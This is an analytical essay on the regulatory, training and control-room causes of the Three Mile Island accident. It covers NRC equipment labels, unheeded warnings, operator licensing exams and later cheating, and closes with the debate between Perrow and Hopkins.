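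The nine earlier failures had not damaged any cores, but nine cases were too few to rule out a serious problem. If each stuck valve had a 1 in 4 chance of leading to core damage, there would still be a 7.5 percent chance that nine of them would cause none.

A regulator could defend putting large pipe breaks first because its job was to protect the public, not the core, and a large break might do more harm outside the plant. The very small release of radioactivity at Three Mile Island supports this argument. The priority would be justified if each large break did enough extra harm to outweigh how much less often large breaks happened. To judge that, the NRC needed to know how often relief valves stuck open, and the label gave nobody a reason to find out.

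### How "generic" problems and open items let plants start

The NRC called a safety problem "generic" when it applied to several plants. The agency could then license any of those plants without first resolving the problem.

There was a sensible reason for this, since one study of a question shared by dozens of plants is cheaper and more consistent than dozens of separate arguments before licensing boards. But a general study need not have a deadline, as a license application does. The Commission found that the NRC had a history of leaving "generic" problems unresolved for many years. Its example was the "anticipated transient without scram", in which the control rods fail to drop after an expected disturbance, such as a loss of feedwater. The NRC did not adopt a rule on the subject until 1984.

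During TMI-2's review in 1976, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended further evaluation of various possible accidents, including improbable ones, before the plant began commercial operation. The NRC's staff classified the recommendation as a "generic issue", which removed the deadline, and two years later TMI-2 received its operating license with the issue unresolved. It is impossible to say whether the evaluation would have covered a stuck relief valve and a misled crew.

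The arrangement was also perverse, because the more plants shared a problem, the stronger the case for calling it "generic" and the more reactors would run with it while they waited for an answer. The calculation above, which rests on assumed chances of operator error, gave 0.003 damaged cores per reactor-year. At that rate, if nine reactors had run for five years before the NRC acted, the chance of at least one damaged core would have been 1 − e^(−0.003 × 9 × 5), or about 13 percent.

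Problems specific to one plant could also stay unresolved. The NRC commonly issued operating licenses to plants that still had "open safety items". The Division of Project Management handled a plant during licensing and was then supposed to transfer it to the Division of Operating Reactors, which had the expertise to supervise a running plant. The second division could refuse a plant with too many open items, which left the plant in what the Commission called a regulatory "limbo", with neither division giving it enough attention. TMI-2 was still in limbo when the accident happened, 13 months after it got its license.

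The date of a plant's construction permit could also exempt it. In 1975 the NRC issued a Standard Review Plan, a set of instructions for its reviewers, but decided not to apply it to plants that had construction permits by September of that year. The plan called for containment buildings to have more than one kind of signal that could trigger sealing. The building at TMI-2 sealed only when the pressure inside rose above 4 pounds per square inch, which took several hours during the accident. Mattson, of the NRC's Division of Systems Safety, said that if the plan's requirements had been reviewed one by one, this one would probably have been extended to plants such as TMI-2. The delay in sealing had little effect on the amount of radioactivity released.

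Another category, "Class 9", covered accidents more severe than those a plant had to be designed for. As early as 1975, the NRC considered requiring extra instruments to help operators diagnose accidents. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, objected partly because the instruments would cover "Class 9" accidents and so went beyond the design requirements. The Commission blamed the industry's opposition for delaying the requirement. Pigford doubted that the NRC's proposal had a sound technical basis or much to do with the accident. He wrote that the instruments at TMI-2 had an adequate range, but the control room displayed only part of it. He was probably right that this dispute did not cause the accident, but the Forum was still using a category to decide whether a measurement was worth having.

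### Warnings that did not reach the operators

Between September 1977 and March 1979, people in several organizations noticed the mistake that the TMI-2 operators would later make.

Joseph Kelly, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer, looked into the Davis-Besse incident of September 24, 1977, in which operators had interrupted high-pressure injection. On November 1, he wrote a memorandum proposing that the company tell its customers when to leave injection running. A colleague replied that he thought the operators had responded correctly.

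The NRC also published a description of the incident, but the Commission found that it did not mention that the operators had interrupted injection. The description appeared under the heading "valve malfunction", not "operator error". A utility that read it could reasonably have concluded that its own crews had nothing to learn from the incident.

In January 1978 Thomas Novak, who headed a branch of NRC reviewers, signed a note warning that a misleading pressurizer level could prompt operators to stop injection too early. The note went to colleagues who reviewed license applications, but the NRC did not send the warning to utilities.

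Thirteen months before the accident, Bert Dunn, who managed Babcock & Wilcox's analysis of emergency cooling, took up Kelly's concern. He wrote that if the Davis-Besse reactor had been at full power, its core might well have been uncovered and its fuel damaged, and he urged the company to give operators clear instructions. Staff in another department worried that operators who followed his advice would let the system "go solid", which instructors had taught them to avoid. They asked for an answer to this technical question, and the company had still not issued the instructions by March 1979.

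Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), reached a similar conclusion from calculations. The TVA was a federal power company that had ordered Babcock & Wilcox reactors. Michelson studied very small leaks and found that the pressurizer could look full while the reactor was losing water. Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards all received his analysis, but none of them alerted the utilities.

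The last warning came from inside the NRC's inspection office. In 1978 an inspector, James Creswell, raised concerns about the interruption of injection at Davis-Besse, but for about five months his efforts led to no action. He then used the agency's "open-door policy" to meet directly with two of the five NRC commissioners, one week before the accident. They thought the matter serious enough to look into.

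The Commission called what was missing "closure". A safety question reaches closure when someone raises it, studies it and decides it, and the decision reaches the people who need it, in this case the control room crews. Kelly, Dunn, Novak, Michelson and Creswell all raised the question, and some of them studied it in depth, but no organization decided it and got the decision to the crews.

This was partly because of how the NRC was organized. The Commission found that the NRC's major offices worked independently and exchanged little information. The members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards served part-time with a very small staff, so they depended on the NRC's staff to follow up their concerns. The inspection office had no formal procedure for reviewing utilities' event reports and relied on individuals to remember past events and spot patterns. The General Accounting Office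 had criticized the NRC in 1978 for lacking a systematic way to evaluate operating experience, and the NRC had not corrected this by the time of the accident.

Utilities and reactor builders also often had a strong financial reason not to examine a problem too closely, because a report might bring stricter rules and it was unclear which of them would have to pay. This may help explain why Babcock & Wilcox did not publicize nine stuck valves. It explains the fate of Dunn's memorandum less well, since a letter of instruction would have cost the company very little. The memorandum seems to have been held up by an unanswered technical question that had no deadline.

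Hindsight makes such warnings look more conspicuous than they were. Engineers at the NRC and Babcock & Wilcox must have raised many concerns in those 18 months that led to nothing, and the Commission searched the files already knowing which one mattered. The warnings were also not all independent, because Kelly, Dunn and Creswell all started from Davis-Besse. But Michelson reached the same concern by analysis, and the Davis-Besse operators had already made the mistake. A concern supported by both analysis and experience, with such a simple remedy, should have stood out even among many others.

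### Pigford's defense of the label

Pigford denied that the NRC's preoccupation with the "safety-related" list was at fault in the accident. He blamed the safety analyses, which did not account for the operators' poor training and inadequate procedures and practices, or for what these weaknesses could lead to if the relief valve stuck open.

The calculation above, which multiplies the frequency of stuck valves by the chance that operators would mishandle one, helps to separate Pigford's view from the Commission's. If the relief valve had been "safety-related", the NRC would have required better testing and a more reliable design, and valves might have stuck less often. But the label would not have reduced the operators' fear of letting the system "go solid". With well-prepared operators, an unreliable valve would usually have been no more than a nuisance, as it had been nine times before.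 Pigford was therefore right that reclassifying the valve would not have removed the main cause of the damage.

Pigford identified that the NRC had missed how equipment without the "safety-related" label called on the safety system too often, but his account is weaker on why nobody noticed. The Commission identified a reason it was easy to miss. The label did not compel the NRC to ignore the failure reports it received, but it gave reviewers and inspectors no duty that would have led them to add up the failures.

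The single-failure criterion raises a similar problem. Pigford was right that the rule, despite its name, made applicants assume several failures at once. It ensured that a plant had spare pumps and power, and TMI-2 had enough working equipment to keep its core covered.

But duplicates protect a plant only if the same cause does not disable them together. TMI-2 had two emergency feedwater lines, and a closed valve blocked each of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each line has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being shut when the plant needs it. If the two are independent, the chance that both are shut is one in a million. If the mistake that shuts one line also shuts the other one time in ten, the chance is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. The test of the system two days before the accident makes a shared cause plausible, though not certain. The crew's decision to cut back injection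 defeated the duplicate pumps in the same way, because the crew acted on the same belief in controlling all of them. Pigford recognized that operators could defeat the safety system but treated this as separate from the single-failure criterion, when it is better seen as a limit of the criterion itself.

### Sorting equipment by risk

The NRC accepted that the old category was too narrow. In its November 1979 response to the Commission, it agreed to take a broader view of which equipment mattered for safety. Its May 1980 action plan included a task to extend utilities' quality assurance lists and rank the equipment on them by importance.

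The NRC took much longer to settle how to treat the relief valve itself. In 1983 its reviewers determined that plants relied on relief valves to cope with a ruptured steam generator tube, one of the design-basis accidents. This contradicted the original reason for not labeling the valves "safety-related", which was that no accident plan needed them. The agency made the reliability of relief and block valves a "generic issue", number 70. In June 1985 Davis-Besse lost all its feedwater, and its relief valve again failed to close properly. NRC's *Issue 125* records that a year later, none of the pressurized-water reactors that used these valves yet had a suitable test program to verify the valves' reliability. In 1990, more than 11 years after Three Mile Island, the NRC settled the matter by asking utilities to include both valves in their quality assurance, maintenance and testing programs.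 It did not require existing plants to replace them with fully "safety-related" ones.

This outcome partly supports both sides. The NRC could improve the valves without changing their label, as Pigford's view would suggest. But the NRC took more than a decade to require testing of a component that had played a part in the country's worst reactor accident, a delay consistent with the Commission's criticism of the two labels.

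In 2004, the NRC made a more general change by adopting a rule, 10 CFR 50.69, that lets a utility sort equipment by its contribution to risk as well as by the "safety-related" label. "Safety-related" equipment that contributes little to risk no longer has to meet many of the special requirements, while unlabeled equipment that contributes a great deal gets more attention. A relief valve that stuck open once every three or four years would almost certainly have received more attention under this rule.

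The sorting relies mainly on a probabilistic risk assessment and on a panel of plant experts who review its results. The assessment is a model that combines the frequencies of many possible failures, much as the calculation above did for two. Its accuracy depends on the failure data and the estimates of human error used in it. An analyst in 1978 who did not know about the nine stuck valves could have run such a model and still ranked the relief valve low.

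The NRC made the rule voluntary, and utilities were slow to adopt it. The agency first approved its use at an operating plant, Vogtle in Georgia, in 2014, and has since approved it for several dozen reactors. Much of the rule's appeal is that it saves money on low-risk "safety-related" equipment. At plants that have not adopted it, the "safety-related" label still determines which equipment must meet most of the special requirements. In May 2025 an executive order gave the NRC 18 months to revise all its regulations, so this rule may change too.

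## Passing the licensing examination and understanding the reactor

The NRC relied mainly on an examination to judge control room operators, and the results gave the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island its strongest evidence that a plant can comply and still be unprepared. Met Ed's training met the NRC's standard but did not prepare operators for the accident. Yet the Commission found that license candidates at Three Mile Island had scored above the national average on both the NRC's licensing examinations and its operating tests, in which candidates show practical skill.

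The scores rule out the explanation that Met Ed had unusually weak candidates. They are not evidence that the training was good, because a national average only allows candidates to be compared with one another. If every program neglected the same subject, a crew could have the highest scores in the country without having learned it.

### What the operators had learned

Met Ed had primary responsibility for training its operators and paid Babcock & Wilcox to do part of the work. Met Ed's instructors decided for themselves what to teach, although they had no more formal education than their students. The station manager, the unit superintendent and the supervisor of operations took no part. Auxiliary operators had no formally defined training program, though some of their tasks could affect the reactor's power or involved radioactive material. Babcock & Wilcox did only what its contract specified.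 Its training department developed the courses on its own, with no formal syllabus or manual and little contact with the engineers who designed the plants.

Kelly and Dunn worked for the company that was training Met Ed's operators. If its engineers and instructors had talked regularly, the two men's warning about high-pressure injection might have reached the crews in a classroom. But the instructors might also not have passed it on, since they shared the worry about "going solid" that delayed Dunn's proposal.

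The courses relied heavily on a simulator, a replica control room in which a computer drives the instruments. Before the accident, the Babcock & Wilcox simulator could not show the water level in the pressurizer rising while the pressure fell, and the exercises did not include accidents with more than one failure. The operators had therefore never practiced on the pattern they met on March 28. If level and pressure fell together in every simulated leak, trainees could reasonably have concluded, wrongly, that a high level meant there was no leak. More hours on that simulator might only have strengthened this belief.

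The training also put little emphasis on how a reactor works, including how water turns to steam in the core. Water boils at a lower temperature when its pressure is lower. At TMI-2's normal pressure, it boils at about 648°F, and the water leaving the core at full power was at roughly 600°F, so it stayed liquid. At 1,300 pounds per square inch, however, water boils at about 577°F. The control room displayed both the pressure and the temperature of the water in the loop, so an operator with a printed table of boiling points could have worked out that the reactor was making steam. That would have given the operator a reason to distrust the pressurizer level.

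Better teaching of theory might not have been enough. Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, came to the problem fresh and was also puzzled. Applying a principle in a noisy control room takes practice as well as knowledge, and the operators had little of either for this kind of accident.

### An average that could hide a failure

The NRC did little to discover these gaps. Its Operator Licensing Branch mostly prepared and gave initial examinations, and occasionally made informal visits to reactor builders. In 1976 it did a paper review of Babcock & Wilcox's course for operators of new plants and made no comment. According to the Commission, the NRC had no criteria for instructors and did not regularly review training programs in depth. It set no minimum education for operators and required no checks on their psychological fitness or criminal records. The unit superintendent and the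 station manager at TMI-2 did not need operators' licenses, as long as they had the experience and training to take the senior examination.

That left the examination to carry most of the weight. A candidate could fail parts of it, including the section on emergency procedures and equipment, and still pass on the average. The pass mark was 70 percent overall. Take a candidate who scores 90, 85, 80, 75 and 30 on five equally weighted sections, with the 30 in emergency procedures. The average is

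(90 + 85 + 80 + 75 + 30) / 5 = 72,

so the candidate passes. The actual written examination for reactor operators had seven sections, which made one bad result even easier to absorb. If the sections counted equally, a candidate with a 30 in one of them needed an average of only about 77 in the other six.

The Commission recommended that candidates be required to pass every section of the examination. It did not specify a pass mark, but this candidate would fail at any mark above 30. Raising only the overall pass mark would have been a weaker remedy. In the table, the third rule uses a pass mark of 70 percent for each section, and the last is the rule the NRC adopted in 1980.

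| Rule | 90, 85, 80, 75, 30 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 0 | 78 in every section |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent overall | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 80 percent overall | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 70 percent in every section | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 80 percent overall and 70 percent in every section | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The averaging rule was a defect, but finding F gives no example of a Three Mile Island operator who passed because of it. Candidates there scored above the national average, so probably few of them needed the rule to pass. It is better evidence of how little the NRC demanded than of why this crew made mistakes.

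### When a score stops being evidence of competence

An examination samples a few dozen of the thousands of facts and skills a job involves, and the examiner infers from the answers whether the candidate has the rest. This works if the questions fairly represent the job and candidates cannot predict which ones will come up.

Teaching to the test spoils the second condition. Suppose a candidate understands a fraction *k* of the subject, and the instructors have correctly guessed a fraction *q* of the questions and drilled the candidate in the answers. The expected score is then

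*q* + (1 − *q*)*k*.

Without drilling, a candidate who understands 30 percent of the subject scores about 30 percent, and one who understands 90 percent scores about 90. If the instructors correctly guess 60 percent of the questions and drill the candidates on the answers, they score about 72 and 96. The weaker candidate now meets the old pass mark, and the gap between the two has shrunk from 60 points to 24. If the instructors guess every question, the gap disappears and the score no longer measures understanding.

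This can happen without anyone cheating. Instructors want their students to pass, candidates need the license for their jobs, and old examinations are a good guide to new ones. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1979), the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that achievement tests can be useful indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but lose their value once the scores become the goal of the teaching.

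A score can also mislead when the examiners leave out something important. If nobody in the industry expects a leak at the top of the pressurizer, no examiner will ask about one, and even with honest grading the score will reflect only the other subjects. An examination could even reward the wrong answer. Given what instructors taught about "going solid", a candidate in 1978 who proposed cutting back injection as the level rose might well have earned full marks.

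There is better evidence that training for Three Mile Island operators before the accident left out material than that it drilled candidates in expected exam questions. The Commission documented what the simulator and the courses omitted, but finding F does not show that instructors drilled candidates. Evidence of memorized answers came two years later, from an inquiry into cheating.

### What the Commission recommended

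Recommendation A.4.a would have made the federal regulator accredit training institutions and require every candidate to graduate from one. The institutions would have to employ qualified instructors, give emergency and simulator training, and teach reactor science, reactor safety and the hazards of radiation. The regulator would also set criteria for operators' qualifications and backgrounds, test candidates strictly on the plant they would run, and periodically review the training programs.

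Under Recommendation C.1, the training institutions could be national, regional or specific to one type of reactor system. They would have entrance requirements, and only candidates with documented equivalent training would be exempt from attending. Recommendation C.2 made each utility responsible for teaching graduates about its own plant. Operators would have to pass every portion of the regulator's examination, both for their first license and for each renewal. Their supervisors would need at least the same training.

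Recommendation C.3 called for operators to train regularly after licensing, learn from operating experience, and concentrate on diagnosing and controlling complex disturbances. Every utility would have ready access to a simulator, and operators would have to perform well on it to keep their licenses. Recommendation C.4 called for research to make simulators more realistic.

Most of this concerned teaching rather than the examination. The proposal for institutions was the boldest because it would have moved basic training away from the companies that needed candidates to pass.

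### The first changes

In July 1979, before the Commission reported, the NRC staff's task force on the lessons of the accident called for a shift technical advisor at every plant. The advisor would have a degree in science or engineering, or the equivalent, and training in how the plant behaves in an accident. Utilities had to have one on each shift from January 1980. This gave control rooms access to some theoretical knowledge long before anyone could retrain all the operators. In 1985 the NRC allowed utilities to combine the job with that of a senior operator who had the necessary background.

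In March 1980 the NRC raised the pass mark to 80 percent overall and required at least 70 percent in each section, which satisfied the Commission's demand that candidates pass every portion. It also added questions on heat transfer, fluid flow and thermodynamics, the most obvious omission from the old examination and the subjects an operator would need to recognize boiling in the core. Besides the questions, an independent review for the NRC also examined how utilities selected and motivated operators and how qualified the agency's own examiners were.

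### Cheating at Three Mile Island

An early test of the reforms came at TMI-1, the undamaged reactor next to TMI-2. After the accident, the NRC kept TMI-1 shut and ordered more training and testing for its operators. In April 1981, two shift supervisors cheated on the NRC's examination for senior operators. A consultant grading the papers for the NRC noticed similar and sometimes identical answers. Both supervisors admitted cheating and resigned at the company's request.

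On August 14 the NRC's executive director, Dircks (1981), sent the investigators' report to the agency's commissioners in *Investigation of Alleged Cheating on Operator Licensing Examinations*. A licensing board that was already considering whether TMI-1 could restart issued a favorable decision on August 27 but left the cheating to be dealt with separately. In October it appointed Gary Milhollin, a law professor, as Special Master to hear the evidence.

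The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Partial Initial Decision* (1982) positively identified four cheaters: the two supervisors and two reactor operators who had shared answers on company tests. The board thought it had probably found almost all the cheating that mattered. It noted that some 30 to 40 licensed staff had not cheated, although they easily could have, particularly on the company's tests.

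A shift supervisor and a reactor operator gave one identical answer and several very similar ones on a company quiz. According to *TMI-1 Restart Board Partial Initial Decision on Cheating* (Kenneke, 1982), a summary for the NRC's commissioners, they had reproduced the company's training materials almost word for word. Milhollin and the board both concluded that the two had probably memorized the material together rather than cheated. A grader could not tell from such answers whether the candidates had copied from each other or whether they understood what they had written.

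The hearing also showed that the company often left weekly quizzes unsupervised and did not always make clear whether candidates could consult their books. Its teaching appeared to stress memorization over understanding. This happened after the accident, when the plant was under exceptional scrutiny, so new pass marks had evidently not been enough to change how the company taught.

In 1979 the supervisor of operations at TMI-2 handed in a take-home examination that a subordinate had partly written. According to the NRC, Met Ed discovered this in July and made the supervisor redo the work, but did not report it. The station manager later certified to the NRC that the supervisor had scored 89.1 percent on a section that included the subordinate's answers. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board called this a false certification. The subordinate, who claimed not to have known that the answers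 were for an examination, was one of the two shift supervisors caught in 1981.

Milhollin found the training inadequate, as Kenneke reports. The board thought the program was well designed but poorly delivered, and still supported the restart. It proposed a fine, required the NRC's staff to audit the program, and required the company to adopt criteria for instructors and check test answers for copying. The board was reassured partly because the operators had done well in October 1981, when the NRC re-examined them under its strictest procedures yet. It acknowledged in its decision that nobody had entered those results in evidence.

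The board was inconsistent about how much an examination can prove. It criticized the NRC's staff for planning to judge the training program solely by results on the NRC's examination, and ordered the audit for that reason. It also thought someone should look into how much that examination relied on memorization. Yet it treated good results on the same examination as a reason to consider the training adequate and to require no further tests. Strict supervision in October made it likely that the candidates had written their own answers, but could not show whether they understood them.

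Three groups appealed the decision to allow the restart to the NRC's appeal board, each on different grounds. In 1984 the appeal board sent the question of training back for another hearing, because the cheating might be a symptom of wider problems. The licensing board again found the training adequate in 1985, and TMI-1 restarted that October.

The new rules raised the pass mark, which probably gave weak candidates more reason to cheat or memorize. A higher pass mark improves candidates' understanding only if studying for the examination also prepares them for an accident. The cheating undermines the idea that the NRC could fix the training of TMI-1's operators mainly by making the test harder, though it does not show that most of them were incompetent.

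### Simulators and accredited training

In 1987 the NRC revised its operator licensing rule to make simulators a regular part of the test. The rule gave every utility four years to have either a simulator that reproduced its own plant's control room or another arrangement approved by the NRC. It also prohibited anyone from compromising the integrity of an examination and extended operators' licenses from two years to six.

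Most operators could now practice with the same layout and controls they used at work. But practicing in a replica of their control room would not have helped the TMI-2 crew if the simulator's computer still made level and pressure fall together in every leak. A simulator also has to calculate how the plant would behave in situations its programmers did not anticipate. The NRC's rules now require utilities to test their simulators' performance and correct errors in the models.

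The federally accredited institutions never appeared. Instead INPO, the industry's own standards body, began accrediting utilities' training programs, and in 1985 the NRC endorsed this arrangement in a nonbinding policy statement. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Worker Training* describes how the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 had already directed the NRC to regulate the training of plant workers. In 1990, after the advocacy group Public Citizen sued, a federal appeals court ruled that the policy statement did not satisfy the law. The NRC issued a binding rule on April 26, 1993, fourteen years after the accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had opposed the restart of TMI-1, counts the rule as a success, though one that took some prodding.

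The rule covers nine kinds of worker, including shift supervisors, technical advisors and maintenance technicians. For each, a utility has to follow five steps:

1. Analyze the job.
2. Derive learning objectives from the analysis.
3. Design and give training that meets the objectives.
4. Check that trainees have mastered them.
5. Evaluate and revise the training according to how people perform at work.

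The last step comes closest to answering the Commission's criticism, because it tests the training against the job and not just against an examination. But operators may go through a whole career without facing a serious accident, so a utility has to judge their readiness for one largely from simulator exercises. If the job analysis leaves out an accident that nobody expects, the later steps are likely to leave it out too.

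The NRC accepts accreditation through INPO as a way to meet the rule. A board that includes people from outside the industry decides whether to accredit each program. Training operators at their own plants makes sense because instructors there know the equipment and can quickly use lessons from recent events. But the utilities fund INPO, and it keeps its detailed evaluations confidential. The NRC could also repeat the old mistake in a new form by treating accreditation as proof that the training works. To guard against this, the agency monitors the accreditation process and inspects training directly. It also still decides who receives a license.

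### Requirements today

A candidate for a reactor operator's license has to score at least 80 percent on a written examination and pass an operating test, part of it on a simulator. The written examination has 75 multiple-choice questions. Candidates for a senior operator's license answer another 25 and need at least 70 percent on those, as well as 80 percent overall.

The NRC has dropped the minimum mark for each section of the reactor operators' written examination. A candidate can pass with 15 wrong answers, and the pass mark alone would not prevent all 15 from being about emergencies. The operating test makes up for much of this weakness, because a candidate who handles emergencies badly on the simulator can fail whatever their written mark. It is also closer to what the Commission wanted, since candidates must act on the instruments, not just describe what to do.

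Since 1999 utilities have been able to write the examinations for their own candidates, subject to the NRC's review and approval, and most now do. The NRC limits how many old questions utilities can reuse and requires many questions to test more than recall. Utility staff know their plant well enough to write realistic questions, but their employer also trains the candidates and needs them to pass. The examination's value therefore depends heavily on how critically the NRC reviews it.

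Licensed operators continue training in a two-year cycle. Their utility gives them an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination every two years. The 1987 rule had also required each operator to pass an NRC examination during the six-year license. In 1994 the NRC dropped this requirement and relied instead on inspecting the utilities' programs. This change departed from the Kemeny Commission's recommendation that the regulator examine operators again at renewal.

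The May 2025 executive order on the NRC's regulations also covers the rules on operator licensing and training, with final revisions due by November 2026. In October 2024 the NRC had already proposed rules for advanced reactors, known as Part 53, that would let operators at some plants work under a general license. Their employer would train and examine them under an NRC-approved program, and the NRC would not examine them individually. To qualify, a plant would have to stay safe without operator action, and its safety features would have to withstand credible operator errors. TMI-2 would not have qualified, because its operators could turn down the injection pumps.

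## Operators, control rooms and procedures as parts of the safety system

The TMI-2 operators could turn down the injection pumps because the plant's designers let them override the automatic equipment. The licensing analysis did not consider what would happen if they overrode it at the wrong time. Roger Mattson of the NRC, who repeatedly used the word "mindset" in his testimony, told the Commission that people had regarded the operator as "a force for good" and so had thought it conservative to leave him out of the analysis.

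### Why leaving out the operators looked cautious

An applicant who relied on operators to help had to argue that they would notice the problem, choose the right response and carry it out in time. It was simpler to assume that they did nothing and show that the automatic equipment was sufficient without them. If operators can only help, a real plant must be at least as safe as the one in the analysis.

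The reasoning fails if operators can also do harm. Let *a* be the chance that the automatic equipment fails in an accident, *h* the chance that the operators then rescue the plant, and *w* the chance that they defeat equipment that is working. An analysis without operators puts the chance of damage at *a*. With operators, it is

*a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*w*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the equipment fails once in 1,000 accidents, that operators prevent damage in half of those cases, and that they defeat working equipment once in 100 accidents. The chance of damage is about 1 in 95, about ten times the figure from an analysis that leaves operators out. Leaving operators out is cautious only if they defeat working equipment less than about once in 2,000 accidents.

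A 1974 government-sponsored study of reactor risks had already identified small leaks as a danger and estimated how often operators would make mistakes. But the NRC did not base licensing on such estimates, and its rules included little about whether people could run a plant in an emergency.

The NRC's design criterion for control rooms required a room from which operators could keep the plant safe in an accident, and it limited the radiation dose they could receive there to 5 rem. It set no comparable standard for whether operators could find and understand the readings they needed. The NRC's guidance on procedures listed the emergencies that a utility had to cover, which ensured that written procedures existed but not that a crew could use them.

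The General Accounting Office compared eight investigations and reported that the NRC had known for some time about many of the deficiencies in equipment, training, design and procedures. Given its regulatory strategy, the agency had not considered most of them important. That fits Mattson's account, since a reviewer who assumes operators will only help has little reason to worry about a confusing control panel.

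### What the operators could see

More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident. Nothing ranked them by importance, and the operators had no way to suppress the trivial ones. Craig Faust, one of the two operators at the controls, told the Commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it gave no useful information. Dozens of alarms stayed lit even during normal operation, so the crew had learned that a lit alarm might not need a response.

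Burns and Roe, the engineering firm that designed the control room, recognized during the design that too many alarms would be dangerous but never resolved the problem. The Commission found that the firm had not systematically evaluated how the room would work in a serious accident. Edward Frederick, the other operator on duty on March 28, 1979, had complained to management in April 1978, after an earlier incident at TMI-2, that the alarm system was little help in analyzing a problem, but Met Ed did not correct the system.

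The control room originally had no indicator for the relief valve. Met Ed installed the misleading light after the valve opened and stayed open during testing on March 29, 1978. The light showed whether the electric current that holds the valve open was on. It went out when the current stopped, even if the valve had stuck open, so operators could not use it to confirm that the valve had closed. An inspection leaves a similar gap when it confirms that a utility has a training program without checking what the operators can do.

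The operators could have inferred that the relief valve was open from the pressure and temperature in the drain tank, which rise when water and steam escape through the valve. But the tank's gauges were on the back of the control panel, where the crew could not see them from their normal positions. The operators also missed two lights showing that the emergency feedwater valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody could explain why the operators had missed the other, which was in plain view.

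Some instruments stopped giving readings when the crew most needed them. The plant computer printed question marks when temperatures at the top of the core exceeded 700°F. Technicians who measured the sensors' signals directly got some readings above 2,000°F, but others were so low that their supervisor distrusted the whole set. The printer that recorded alarms fell more than two hours behind events and at one point jammed, so the crew could not use it to work out what had happened first.

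Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980) examined the control room for Mitchell Rogovin's inquiry in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*. Human factors is the study of how equipment and working conditions suit the people who use them. The researchers concluded that the crew's errors came from inadequate equipment design, displays, procedures and training, not from deficiencies in the operators themselves. Nobody had worked out which information each task required, so the panels left out some important measurements and buried others among details the operators did not need.

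TMI-2 was not unusual in this respect. Two years before the accident, Joseph Seminara, Wayne Gonzalez and Stuart Parsons had published *Human Factors Review of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Design* (1977), a study for the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research organization. They found similar faults in all five control rooms they visited. At one plant, the operators had fitted beer-tap handles to two adjacent, identical levers to tell them apart. For control rooms, at least, the industry therefore had evidence of a wider problem before the accident, which bears on Pigford's complaint that the Commission generalized from one plant.

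### Procedures that depended on a diagnosis

Met Ed had organized its emergency procedures by event, as was usual at the time. One document covered a loss of coolant, for example, and another a pressurizer failure. Each listed the symptoms and then the actions to take. A crew therefore had to recognize the accident, at least roughly, before it could pick the right document.

On March 28 the rising pressurizer level did not match the symptoms in the loss-of-coolant procedure, so the crew did not follow its instructions.

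The instructions for a leak required operators to consider pressure as well as water level before cutting back high-pressure injection, and the pressure was far too low. But a separate plant precaution prohibited them from filling the pressurizer completely with water except during pressure tests. Cutting back injection therefore violated the instructions if the plant had a leak, but otherwise seemed to follow the precaution. The crew could not tell which instruction applied without first diagnosing whether there was a leak, and the procedures were supposed to help them do that.

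The Commission called the relevant procedures "at least very confusing" and thought operators could read them as supporting what the crew did. Better wording would have helped, but it would not have solved the problem of accidents with several causes. Engineers can write 20 procedures for a plant with 20 faults that could each start an emergency. But those faults can occur in 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, and no utility could write a procedure for each combination or expect operators to choose among them under pressure.

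### The dispute over operator error

The NRC's inspection office published its own investigation, NUREG-0600, in August 1979. The inspectors concluded that the crew could have prevented the accident by following the plant's procedures and letting the emergency equipment operate. They investigated what Met Ed did, not how the NRC had licensed and supervised the plant, so they were more likely to find fault with the operators than with the agency.

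The Commission agreed that the operators' inappropriate actions were the main factor that turned a minor incident into a serious accident. But it did not accept this as an explanation, because the operators did not know that the procedures applied. It pointed to their poor training, the confusing procedures, the control room, and the failure of several organizations to pass on the lessons of earlier incidents. It concluded that these deficiencies made an accident like Three Mile Island "eventually inevitable", whether or not operator error explained this particular case.

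Both sides could accept that the core would have survived if the crew had left the pumps running, but they disagreed about what should change so that another crew would do so. The Davis-Besse crew, who had similar training, had already made the same mistake in 1977, so replacing or disciplining the TMI-2 operators would not have solved the problem.

The inspectors have a stronger case on the block valve, because the 130°F rule depended on one reading and required no diagnosis. But Met Ed had disregarded the rule for so long that its management was at least as much at fault as the crew on duty that morning.

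### Perrow's "normal accident" and Hopkins's reply

Charles Perrow, a sociologist, thought that neither operators nor attitudes were the main cause. He had written an analysis for the Commission at the request of Cora Marrett, the sociologist among its members, and developed the argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow classified systems by complexity and coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, leaving people little time to think.

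Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, several small failures will occasionally combine into an accident that the operators cannot understand while it is happening. He called this a "normal accident" because it follows from the nature of the system, not because it happens often. He counted four failures in the first 13 seconds of the TMI-2 accident, from the loss of feedwater to the misleading valve light, each manageable alone.

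Perrow also thought that no organization could manage such a complex, tightly coupled system well. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control and rehearsed responses. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact. He concluded that the United States should abandon nuclear power, whereas the Commission had proposed to reform it.

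The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in reply, in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001), that ordinary management failures explain the accident, above all the failure to act on warnings and to pass information to the people who needed it. The same failures appear in many other disasters, while Perrow's theory seems to fit very few. Hopkins thought Perrow wanted to shift blame away from front-line operators, and pointed out that an explanation based on management does this equally well. In an earlier article, *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999), he had complained that Perrow's two properties were too poorly defined to measure.

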